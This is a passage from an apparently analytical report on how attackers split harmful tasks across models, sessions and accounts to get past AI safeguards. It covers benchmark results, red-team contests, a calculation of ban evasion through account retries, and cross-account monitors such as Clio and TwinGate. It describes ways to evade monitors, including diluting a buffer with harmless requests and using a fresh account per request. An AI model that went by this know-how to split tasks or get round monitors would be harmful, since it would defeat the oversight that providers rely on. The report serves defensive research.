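Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger open-weight models as the attacker. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help. Qwen2.5-72B went from 68% to 78%. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, 37 points, but it had refused many of the questions when working alone, which lowered its starting score. Since an attacker can train the refusals out of an open-weight model fairly cheaply, the smaller gains are probably closer to what a capable attacker would get from GPT-5.

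With Gemini 2.5 as the strong model, the uplift ranged from 12 to 47 points, so better helpers did not eliminate it. Brown and colleagues also point out that even an attacker with an equally good model may benefit from a provider's faster hardware or better tools. Their test doesn't measure either advantage.

Splitting gave only modest uplift on 15 cybersecurity questions produced by the same method, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them to begin with.

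### Splitting work among agents

Attackers want models to do practical work as well as answer questions. In the espionage case described earlier, software assigned tasks to many agents. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a similar arrangement in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* and tested it on Cybench, a set of exercises that require finding a hidden piece of text by analysing or breaking into a practice system.

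The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It received the whole task and gave GPT-5.2 agents narrow jobs, each presented as ordinary engineering. Each agent started in a fresh session, and a database stored the results for the supervisor to combine. On ten hard exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 36.7% by delegating to ten GPT-5.2 agents. It solved 40.0% when it didn't disguise the jobs, so the disguise lowered its success rate only slightly. With other limits on the number of agents, it solved 20 to 23%.

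GPT-5.2 was evidently willing to help even without the disguise, since it solved 44.4% of a partly different set of 12 exercises by itself when given them whole. The experiment therefore shows that a weak model can use a stronger one's abilities, but not that splitting a task gets around refusals. The attacker could have got similar results by asking GPT-5.2 directly, but split the tasks to avoid the monitor. Brown and colleagues treated the exercises as forbidden for the test, while saying that real services need not refuse them.

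On the same 12 exercises, they also tried splitting the task within one session. A supervisor that chose each request after seeing the previous reply solved 63.9%, while one that fixed all its requests in advance solved 27.8%. An adaptive attack can evidently do much better than a fixed plan, and can also do better than the strong model working alone.

Delegation stopped helping when the supervisor was a stronger model, as happened with Qwen3-235B in the biology test. GLM-5, a model from Zhipu, solved 90% of the ten hard exercises both by itself and when it delegated disguised jobs to GPT-5.2. An attacker who could run GLM-5 without safeguards would gain nothing on these exercises by delegating.

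### Tests on newer models

The test with the most recent models is DecompBench, which was built specifically to test splitting (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026, *Hidden in Plain Sight*). It has 253 harmful tasks, including stealing data, falsifying audit logs and tampering with invoices, set in a simulated company with its own database, code repository and messaging system. Kothamasu and colleagues generated the tasks from 101 handwritten templates, each laying out an attack as a chain of steps that depend on one another, so they knew in advance that each task could be split.

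GPT-4o divided each task into six pieces on average. The researchers gave the agent under test one piece at a time and cleared its conversation history after each, to imitate an attacker who uses a new account for every piece. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made all the required changes in the company's systems, and a task counted as refused if the agent declined any piece. The table gives the percentage of tasks.

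| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88 | 6 | 0 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 | 6 | 0 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 9 | 0 | 64 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90 | 6 | 3 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 17 | 0 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96 | 15 | 0 | 43 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24 | 2 | 16 | 32 |

The effect on refusals is large and consistent across all eight categories of harm. Newer models did somewhat better. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16 points fewer of the split tasks than GPT-5. Just under half of that difference came from additional refusals, and the rest came from tasks that it attempted and failed. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed those failures to overthinking, which nobody designed as a protection and which may not last. They ran each of the larger models only once, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released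 newer models since.

A real attacker might do better than these figures. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote all the pieces in advance, and the attack did not adapt when the agent refused one. A real attacker could reword a refused piece or take it to another company's model.

The uplift over what attackers already have is probably smaller than the table suggests. Kothamasu and colleagues' weak model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none of the 253 tasks. But anyone can download Qwen3-Coder-30B, which completed 16% of the tasks without splitting them, despite refusing a quarter of them. Compared with that model, the best uplift in the table falls from 68 points to about 53. GLM-5.3 is also open-weight, and a version with its refusals removed would have been a more informative comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

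How much splitting helps also depends on the tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on another benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, which spreads its tasks over several turns. Splitting raised the success rate from 33% to 49% on that benchmark, compared with a rise from 0% to 68% on DecompBench. GPT-5-mini had refused fewer than half of the MT-AgentRisk tasks when it got them whole, so there were fewer refusals to avoid by splitting.

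Clearing the history also only partly imitates separate accounts. In DecompBench, later pieces use files that earlier pieces left in the company's systems. Real accounts working this way would all need access to the same systems, which the provider or the victim might notice. Questions like A, B and C don't require shared access, so they don't carry this risk of detection.

None of these experiments required the attacker to open, pay for or keep real accounts. One program sent every request and received every answer, so the attacker never lost an account to a ban or misplaced a result. The figures show what an attacker could achieve after solving those problems, and a provider's account controls would lower the figures by an unknown amount.

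### Can a monitor see the purpose in one piece?

An attacker needs to get an answer and also avoid being flagged by a monitor. Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, would flag split requests and jailbreaks.

Brown and colleagues report the results as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests, so it was only a little better than guessing on the split requests. After they trained it on examples of exactly these attacks, which favours the defender, its AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for split requests.

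With an AUC of 0.76, the classifier would raise mostly false alarms on a real service, where few requests are harmful. When one request in 100 was harmful and the classifier had to catch 90% of the harmful ones, only about 1.5% of its flags were correct, and it flagged more than half of the harmless requests.

This test was difficult in one respect, because the harmless requests were pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which are also about dangerous biology. A classifier would more easily distinguish an attacker's question from a request for a cooking recipe, but a provider that serves biologists has to make the harder distinction too.

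The strong models' refusals suggest that the pieces were not fully disguised. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the pieces it received, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%. Splitting still succeeded, partly because Qwen could work from incomplete answers.

The pieces in DecompBench were better hidden. Three safety classifiers not used to build the benchmark labelled about 97% of them harmless when given each piece alone. One person checked a sample of 150 and agreed with the classifiers on 95 to 99%. Even so, a low rate of flagged pieces adds up over a campaign. The other 3% is about 46 of the 1,522 pieces, and if each belonged to a different task, a classifier would have flagged something in 18% of the attacks. Each flag would still identify only one piece of the attack.

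In their 2026 study, Brown and colleagues measured how well GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, recognised the Cybench attacks when it monitored one agent's session at a time. At modest false positive rates, it caught nearly all the attacks that split the task within one session but only about 20% of those that spread it over many agents. A stronger monitor might have done better.

In a second experiment, the researchers mixed the same kind of attack into a large volume of harmless traffic. The same sort of monitor, still judging each session separately, caught 75% of campaigns when there were ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, and 55% when there were a hundred, at false positive rates of about 3% and 1.5%. These results are hard to reconcile with those of the first experiment, and the researchers don't explain the difference. One reason may be that the second experiment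 counted a campaign as caught if the monitor denied any one of its harmful requests. With ten agents making requests, the monitor has many chances to deny one, but the attacker may still finish the job with the others.

How far an attack gets before the monitor first flags it may therefore matter more than whether the monitor ever flags it. On average, the monitor caught attacks split within one session when they had only just gained access to the target. The distributed attacks took more than twice as many actions before detection, enough to complete nearly the whole break-in.

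## What does a test by one red-teamer measure, and what does it miss?

Researchers who study split tasks score the finished task, even when its pieces came from different sessions. Companies that test their own safeguards usually score transcripts instead. The organisers list things the model should never provide, and a tester spends hours or weeks trying to get the model to provide one. A person or another model then checks each transcript for a prohibited answer.

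Such a test remains a single-tester evaluation even if a thousand people take part. Suppose that they produce transcripts $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and that the grader gives $g(t_i) = 1$ to a transcript with a prohibited answer and 0 to any other. Whether the safeguards failed then depends on

$$\max_i \, g(t_i),$$

which is 1 if at least one tester succeeded. An attacker who pools answers cares about a different quantity, $h(t_1, \dots, t_n)$, which is 1 if the transcripts together are enough to complete the harmful task. In the example of A, B and C, each transcript scores 0, so the maximum is 0, while $h$ is 1. More testers would give the organisers a better idea of whether anyone can get a prohibited answer out of one conversation, but still nobody would have calculated $h$.

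Pooling also matters when testers get only part of what they wanted. Suppose a contest has ten forbidden questions and counts only a jailbreak that gets all ten answered. Ten testers each get answers to two questions, chosen at random, so the organisers report that no tester succeeded. Together, though, the testers would have about nine of the ten answers on average, because the chance that all of them miss a given question is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

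### Contests for a universal jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a contest with rules like these, which Anthropic ran to test classifiers trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated total of 3,000 hours or more attacking a guarded Claude model, for a reward of up to $15,000. To win, they needed a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight levels, mainly about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants, who spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it in total, four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

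*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor to Anthropic's older classifier system, which examined outputs in isolation. The new system judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and its final version needs less than a fortieth of the extra computing power that the first design of this kind used. Red-teamers attacked the new systems for more than 1,700 hours, and the researchers compared them by how often testers found a vulnerability and how long the quickest discovery took. The final version did best on both measures, and no tester found a universal jailbreak for the full set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. However, companies have little reason to extend a classifier beyond a single conversation when the tests score each conversation separately.

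OpenAI set similar terms for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), the company offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got past all five of its biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. An entrant who used a different prompt for each question would not have qualified for the main prize, though OpenAI offered smaller awards for partial success.

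### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested their current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a much larger effort. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra's safeguards with a mixture of human experts and automated tools, using a special testing API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. A jailbreak counted only if it got the model to do more of what OpenAI's policies forbid and left it able to do the work, since a disguise that fools the safeguards can also make the answers worse. For cyber misuse, OpenAI measured that ability with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. None of the organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

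OpenAI also ran automated attacks, and one measured portion took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for the tested model alone. The attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. They found new jailbreaks and used them to get some help with developing exploits. OpenAI then added protections against these jailbreaks.

The company does not say how many testers, hours or accounts the four organisations used, or whether a flagged tester could lose access. The testers worked through a testing API that gave the reasons for its blocks, so ordinary bans probably did not apply.

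In another of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker talks to the model over many turns and adapts to its answers. The attacker gets $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is stricter than averaging over the attempts, and it accounts for an attacker's persistence. But the test still scores each attempt separately and takes the worst result, so 50 harmless-looking answers that add up to something harmful would count as 50 successes for the model.

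Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarizes the cyber test results but doesn't give the number of testers, hours or accounts. It reports that the safeguards were about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier model, and that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). However, outside evaluators often study a model's abilities or behaviour rather than its safeguards against misuse.

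Some AI companies are trying to standardise what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic and partner companies have drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and OpenAI says it is working with others in the industry on a common rating system. A shared scale would make results from different companies easier to compare. But Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting" a model to bypass its safeguards, and the prompts in a decomposition attack can be ordinary. Such a prompt would get no severity rating because it isn't a jailbreak.

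OpenAI describes a wider threat than its published tests cover. It warns in the Astra card that a user "can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", and says it assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns. Yet it reports no result for a test in which an attacker spreads one task over several accounts to get past its misuse safeguards. It may have run such a test privately, since it keeps some details of its internal safeguards report secret to avoid helping attackers.

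OpenAI does publish a test of one safeguard that works across conversations. For replies about self-harm and violence, it evaluated Astra with "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations, presumably those of one user. So a company that has built a safeguard that uses several conversations can also test it on several.

### What these tests establish

When a tester's attack succeeds, it shows that the weakness exists, and the organisers can usually replay the attack to confirm it. OpenAI asks its outside testers for the full record of each attack for this purpose. The result holds even if the tester didn't behave like a real criminal, because a criminal could do the same thing.

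Failing to find a jailbreak is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every 570 hours. They would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Anthropic's experience in 2025 is consistent with this. Its contest produced no universal jailbreak in about 3,000 hours, but its later public demonstration produced one in about 3,700 hours. The two tests used different questions.

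Testers' hours also give a rough measure of how hard a weakness is to find. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. That increase is useful to know even though both systems failed.

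The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak depends on the tester. Astra's testers had information that ordinary attackers lack, so an equally skilled attacker without it would probably have needed longer. Many real attackers are less skilled, but they can wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak.

A successful jailbreak may also be of little use to an attacker. Brown and colleagues (2025) argue that internet searches and open-weight models without safeguards are enough for most of the tasks in existing safety tests. With a simple jailbreak, most of the models they tested, including weak ones, scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A grader would record a safeguard failure on such tasks, even though the attacker would have gained no uplift. OpenAI's requirement that a jailbreak preserve the model's ability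 helps if the benchmark includes tasks that weaker models can't do.

### What the design leaves out

Graders can miss harm even when one person sends all the requests. In January 2025 a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues note that he had not asked how to build a bomb, which is the kind of request a red-teamer would try. A grader with a list of prohibited answers might have passed each reply.

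Brown and colleagues also mention people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of the application, such as writing cover letters and answering interview questions. Honest applicants make the same requests. They argue that a provider has to compare the activity of many users to detect this kind of fraud, which is impossible from a single transcript.

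Most red-team tests also leave out other users' traffic. A safeguard that refused everything would get a perfect score from a tester who only makes harmful requests, so good evaluators include harmless ones too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, did this in its BioTIER test of Astra. Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

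SecureBio judged the requests one by one, which is the right way to test a per-conversation safeguard. A cross-account monitor makes different errors. For example, it may wrongly connect three strangers who happen to ask for A, B and C, but only if their requests are in the traffic. If the red-teamers are the only users in a test, every group of related requests comes from them, so the monitor would look much more accurate than it is.

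Contests may also discourage cooperation. If only the first universal jailbreak wins $25,000, an entrant who has found half of one has good reason not to share it. Members of a criminal group have the opposite incentive, and can split the work so that one person handles the biology, another the programming and a third keeps the accounts active. The organisations that tested Astra were probably closer to such a group, since they have worked with OpenAI over several launches and learned its policies and criteria. But even if a team shares its discoveries, the test is still a single-tester evaluation if the organisers judge each attempt alone.

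A test by one red-teamer leaves out some information that would help the defender. In a 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, red-teamers with full knowledge of how a cross-account monitor worked attacked it for two months. The study found that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack on several accounts. The red-teamers were among the study's authors, so other attackers might have been more or less careful. Still, a grader who reads 20 similar attempts separately misses their similarity, which is the clearest sign that they belong together.

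A test by one red-teamer also leaves out the provider's investigators. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a person, and may then restrict or ban it. OpenAI says it is "less concerned" about a single response that gets past one layer of its biological safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow the attacker down. That is reasonable, but a test that ends with the first prohibited answer doesn't measure how much these obstacles slow an attacker down. An attacker may work for a year, which is long enough for investigators to notice the activity and for the attacker to replace any accounts it loses.

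### Fifty requests and a ban

A simple calculation shows how much depends on bans. Suppose that a harmful project needs answers to 50 requests. The service has a 2% chance of flagging each request, and one flag blocks the answer and closes the account. An attacker with a single account finishes only if none of the requests is flagged, which has a probability of

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

Now suppose that the attacker sends each request from a fresh account and, if the service flags it, tries once more from another. A request fails only if the service flags it twice, so the attacker finishes with a probability of

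$$(1 - 0.02^2)^{50} \approx 0.98.$$

With the same 2% chance of a flag, the safeguard stops nearly two-thirds of attackers in the first case and one in fifty in the second. The attacker uses about 51 accounts on average.

The gain comes entirely from the retry. With 50 accounts and no second attempts, the chance of getting all 50 answers would still be 36%. Nor does the attacker need so many accounts. One who stays on the same account until it is closed, and only then opens another, needs one more account than there are flags. The chance that four accounts are enough is

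$$\sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{49+k}{k} \, 0.02^k \, 0.98^{50} \approx 0.98.$$

If the service judges each request on its own, four accounts used in turn work as well as about 51 used at the same time. The reason to use a separate account for each request is to defeat a stateful monitor, which keeps track of earlier requests.

These figures assume that flags are independent, that the provider can't link the accounts, and that every unflagged answer is good enough to use. Independence is the more doubtful of the first two assumptions. A service could also average 2% by always flagging one particular request out of the 50 and never flagging the others. The attacker would then fail however many accounts they used, unless rewording the request helped. Real classifiers are probably somewhere in between, since a request that looks suspicious once is likely to look suspicious again.

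Linkage matters just as much. If every ban led the provider to all of the attacker's other accounts, the chance of finishing would fall back to 36%. If each ban had an even chance of doing so, and the attacker could otherwise retry without limit, it would be

$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.99}\right)^{50} \approx 0.60.$$

The two easy ways to run a red-team test here are to remove a tester at the first flag, which would give a result of 36%, or never to remove anyone, which would give close to 100% because the tester could keep trying until every request got through. A real attacker's chance of success is somewhere between the two, and depends on what a new account costs and how well the provider links accounts.

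### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from the conversations. Within about a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, wrote that the company had carried out user studies with varied groups of people and had stress-tested Tay under many conditions. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked one, he wrote, and "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

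The case is often used as a warning about testing. It shows that careful tests before release can miss what a crowd finds within hours, but it is weaker evidence about coordination. Lee did not identify the vulnerability. Reporters found that users could make Tay repeat whatever they typed after a simple command, which one tester working alone could have discovered. Coordination may mainly have supplied more people to try things and an audience for the worst results. But to the extent that the crowd's messages changed how Tay talked to everyone else, a lone tester would probably have sent too few to see the effect. Unlike many attackers today, the people involved had no need to hide that they were acting together.

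### Does one good jailbreak make coordination unnecessary?

An attacker with a universal jailbreak can get the whole answer in one conversation, so testing for anything more complicated may seem wasteful, and there is evidence for this view. In the biology experiment by Brown and colleagues, jailbreaks did about as well on several models as splitting did, and the criminals whose logs Talos recovered often needed only a false claim of ownership. A company that hasn't yet dealt with simple jailbreaks should probably do that first.

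The argument becomes weaker as safeguards improve. In the same experiment, splitting had its clearest lead on GPT-5, which refused almost every question asked directly. Known jailbreaks can also stop working quickly. OpenAI tested Astra, without its production safeguards, on biology prompts that automated attackers had written to break earlier models. Astra refused 97.3% of those in the high-risk category, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the comparison overstates Astra's advantage because the prompts were aimed at its predecessors. OpenAI can also block a jailbreak soon after someone reports it, but that doesn't help against ordinary questions about A. An attacker looking for a jailbreak may still need many accounts to keep going as accounts are banned.

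### Can one tester imitate many users?

One person can test coordination with a program that runs 50 sessions, much as in the experiments on splitting.

But such a program imitates only the requests. If all 50 sessions run through one testing API, the provider knows from the start that they belong together, so the test can't show whether the provider would have discovered the connection from payments, network addresses or timing. If the organisers hide the connection from the monitor, they are assuming that nothing links the accounts, which few attackers achieve. Even DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, according to Anthropic. One tester also can't easily reproduce the habits of 50 different people, or the millions of real users among whom an attacker hides.

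The number of testers matters less than whether anyone assesses their answers in combination. Adding accounts would not be enough if the grader still scored each session separately. But a test by one person with 50 accounts would no longer be a single-tester evaluation if the organisers judged the sessions together, enforced bans and included harmless background traffic.

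## How can a monitor find misuse spread over many accounts?

A provider has to choose which conversations to compare before it can judge them together. A million conversations contain about 500 billion pairs and 170 quadrillion groups of three, and an attack like A, B and C could be in any of those groups. The provider therefore needs a method that takes little computation to pick out a few conversations that might be related, which a person or a language model can then read together. Grouping conversations by account name takes the least computation, but it fails once the attacker changes accounts. Most of the other methods compare what the conversations are about.

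### One account's history

The narrowest monitors that use earlier requests follow a single session. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed in 2025, a lightweight "sequential monitor" that tracks where a user's requests are heading during a session. Opening a new session resets it. The accompanying dataset contains 4,641 tasks split into steps but no unrelated one-off requests, so researchers can't use it to measure how often such a monitor would interfere with people who ask a single ordinary question.

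The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested in 2025 covers all of an account's sessions. In their first design, a classifier read the account's most recent requests, up to about 100. That worked when around half of the attacker's requests were harmful, but an attacker can push harmful requests out of this window by sending enough harmless ones. So they kept the most suspicious requests instead of the latest. Their retrained Llama Guard scores every request, a buffer holds the top 30, and a language model reads the buffer and classifies the user as harmful or not. The service denies all further requests from a user classified as harmful.

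How much the buffer helped depended on the model that read it. With Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for buffers, but with the much smaller Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. This suggests that collecting prompts in a buffer helps little if the model can't recognise the pattern across them.

Harmless requests still dilute the buffer, though more slowly than they dilute a list of recent requests. Suppose an attacker sends 400 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.76. The 30 highest-scoring requests would include about six harmful ones, compared with one or two in 30 picked at random. If the same 20 harmful requests were spread among 4,000, the buffer would hold only one or two. Brown and colleagues simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests and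 found that dilution could still raise the false positive rate considerably for every classifier they tried.

All of this assumes the attacker uses one account. An attacker who divides the 20 harmful requests among five accounts leaves four in each account's buffer, so no buffer contains the whole task.

### Sorting all the traffic by subject

A provider that doesn't know which accounts belong together can look for conversations that resemble one another. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this with large samples of Claude conversations. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what task the user wanted done. Another model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups similar lists into clusters. A model then reads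 a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description for it. There may be thousands of clusters, so a model also helps to arrange them into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

In ordinary research use, four steps protect privacy. The model leaves private details out of the summaries, the system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, the model leaves private details out of the cluster descriptions, and another model removes any cluster whose description still reveals private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from this kind of output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. They don't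 claim a mathematical guarantee, because one is hard to prove for free-text descriptions.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off two of these steps, the minimum cluster size and the final check. If the minimum size applied, a network of a dozen accounts might never appear in the results. A small number of staff can also trace the results back to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues report three kinds of coordinated abuse found with Clio. In the first, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In the second, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were coordinated.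 In the third, accounts resold access to Claude. Several of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but Clio grouped the conversations because their meanings were similar.

In these cases, as in the distillation campaigns described earlier, the accounts all did much the same thing many times. Clio is well suited to finding that kind of misuse, but Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding rare misuse, such as a single extreme case. It would probably miss A, B and C for a different reason. Clio would put the attacker's question about A in a cluster with the students' questions about A, and the question about B in a cluster with the technicians' questions, and nothing in either cluster would link the two.

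It is also not known how much coordinated abuse Clio misses. Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio could recover the subjects of 19,476 synthetic conversations, and it placed 94% in the right category, so Brown and colleagues are a little unfair when they complain that it "publishes no quantitative evaluations". But sorting conversations by subject is easier than finding abuse, and for abuse Tamkin and colleagues give only examples.

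Clio can also reveal errors in other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues compared its clusters with the decisions of Anthropic's classifiers and found groups of harmless conversations that the classifiers had often flagged, including requests for help with résumés and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Someone reviewing flags one at a time would take much longer to notice this pattern. The classifiers had also flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

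### Clustering while the attack is under way

Clio works on stored conversations, so an attacker may have finished before anyone opens the cluster. In their 2026 study, Brown and colleagues tried to cluster transcripts quickly enough to refuse a request. Reclustering all $N$ earlier transcripts for each new request would be far too slow, because the work grows with $N^2$. Even a plain search for the most similar transcripts requires $N$ comparisons. Their monitor keeps a running set of clusters and compares each new request only with the cluster centres, which are far fewer than the transcripts.

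1. A standard monitor reads the request together with its conversation and gives it a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector $e_t$.
3. The program finds the cluster whose centre $c_j$ is most similar to it,

$$j^{\star} = \arg\max_j \,\langle e_t, c_j \rangle.$$

If even the most similar cluster is not similar enough to the request, the program starts a new cluster with it. Otherwise, the program adds the request to the existing cluster and updates that cluster's centre.

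4. The program adds the request and its score to the cluster's list of suspicious material, leaving out duplicates.
5. If the request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence from other sessions, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has enough evidence when its $k$ highest scores add up to more than a threshold $\theta$ and at least $k$ earlier entries are above a minimum score. For example, suppose $k$ is 5 and $\theta$ is 2. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.45, add up to 2.25 and trigger a review. A monitor that looks at one conversation at a time and refuses only requests that score above 0.8 would let all five through.

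The second model is instructed to treat similar behaviour in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. That makes sense for catching this kind of attack, but a class of students working on the same security exercise would also show similar behaviour across sessions.

The second model is slow, but the program rarely calls it, so for about 99% of requests the whole procedure took hardly longer than the standard monitor alone. After red-teamers attacked early versions for two months, Brown and colleagues changed the design so that the second model could draw on several related clusters instead of one.

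To test the monitor, the researchers hid 50 of the distributed Cybench attacks described earlier in traffic from ordinary coding and web-browsing agents, and repeated the test with five different samples of that traffic. The standard monitor used the same model (GPT-4.1 mini) and safety instructions as the one being tested, so the comparison isolates the effect of looking across conversations. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

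| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1 to 87.2 | 2.35 to 3.09 |
| 100 | Standard | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0 | 4.30 |

Comparing conversations across accounts helps. With the larger amount of background traffic, the cross-account monitor caught about 11 more campaigns in every hundred than the standard monitor at the same false positive rate. When set to catch 85% of campaigns, it disturbed fewer than half as many harmless conversations. It was also quicker at that setting, though the slowest 1% of its detections still took about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor.

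Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Their table doesn't show this clearly, since the gap is 6 to 12 points with ten harmless conversations per attack conversation and about 11 points with a hundred. Both monitors did catch fewer campaigns when there was more harmless traffic, but that test also used a stricter setting. A large provider's traffic would contain far more than a hundred harmless conversations per attack conversation.

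These results also somewhat overstate how well both monitors work. A campaign counts as caught after a single refusal, and the harmless traffic came from agents fixing software or using websites. It included no penetration testers or security students, whose requests would most resemble the attacker's. On a real service, the false positive rate for these users could be much higher than the average.

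The method also needs the subtasks to be similar enough to fall into the same cluster or related ones. Brown and colleagues expect subtasks to carry subtle traces of the exploit they serve, and in their tests they often did. But in those tests, all the subtasks in one attack concerned the same practice system, whereas A, B and C might involve topics as unrelated as fireworks regulations and the speed of a bullet.

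### Teaching a model which pieces go together

An ordinary embedding model places questions about the same topic, such as wiring, close together. For TwinGate, Sun, Li and colleagues trained an embedding model to place pieces of the same harmful task close together, however different their wording. They trained it on thousands of harmful tasks that other models had already split into pieces, and used harmless requests only as examples to keep at a distance. They also included the original harmful request in training, so that pieces with nothing obvious in common could each move closer to it and therefore to each other.

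On a live service, TwinGate stores an embedding of every request from every user. It blocks a new request that is close enough to any one earlier request in this trained embedding space. It uses no account names, network addresses or other information about the sender. To limit false alarms, a second, ordinary embedding model first checks whether the new request is nearly the same as one TwinGate has already judged. If so, the new request gets the same decision.

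Sun, Li and colleagues tested TwinGate on a tenth of a dataset with 3.6 million requests and about 8,700 harmful tasks. No harmful task appeared in both training and testing. TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the attacker got one or two answers before the first block. When attackers adapted to the defence, 18% of their attacks succeeded.

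TwinGate's false positive rate is much lower than the online monitor's 1.47%, but it is measured per request, while the monitor's is measured per conversation. At TwinGate's limit of 0.2%, a harmless conversation of ten requests would have about a 2% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors were independent. The two systems also faced different attacks, so these numbers don't show which is better.

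It is also unclear how well TwinGate would handle attackers and customers unlike those in its dataset. The same three models split both the training tasks and the test tasks. They also processed the harmless tasks, so TwinGate could not simply learn to recognise the models' style, but a person might divide a task quite differently. The harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and chat, which probably include few from electricians with a professional interest in overloaded circuits. An electrician's question about them would be a matched benign request, and TwinGate would have only the wording to judge it by.

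The check for near-duplicates creates a related weakness. If a student has already asked about A and received an answer, an attacker who asks almost the same thing will get one too. It is reasonable to answer the student's classmates this way, but TwinGate cannot distinguish them from the attacker.

### Following files and addresses

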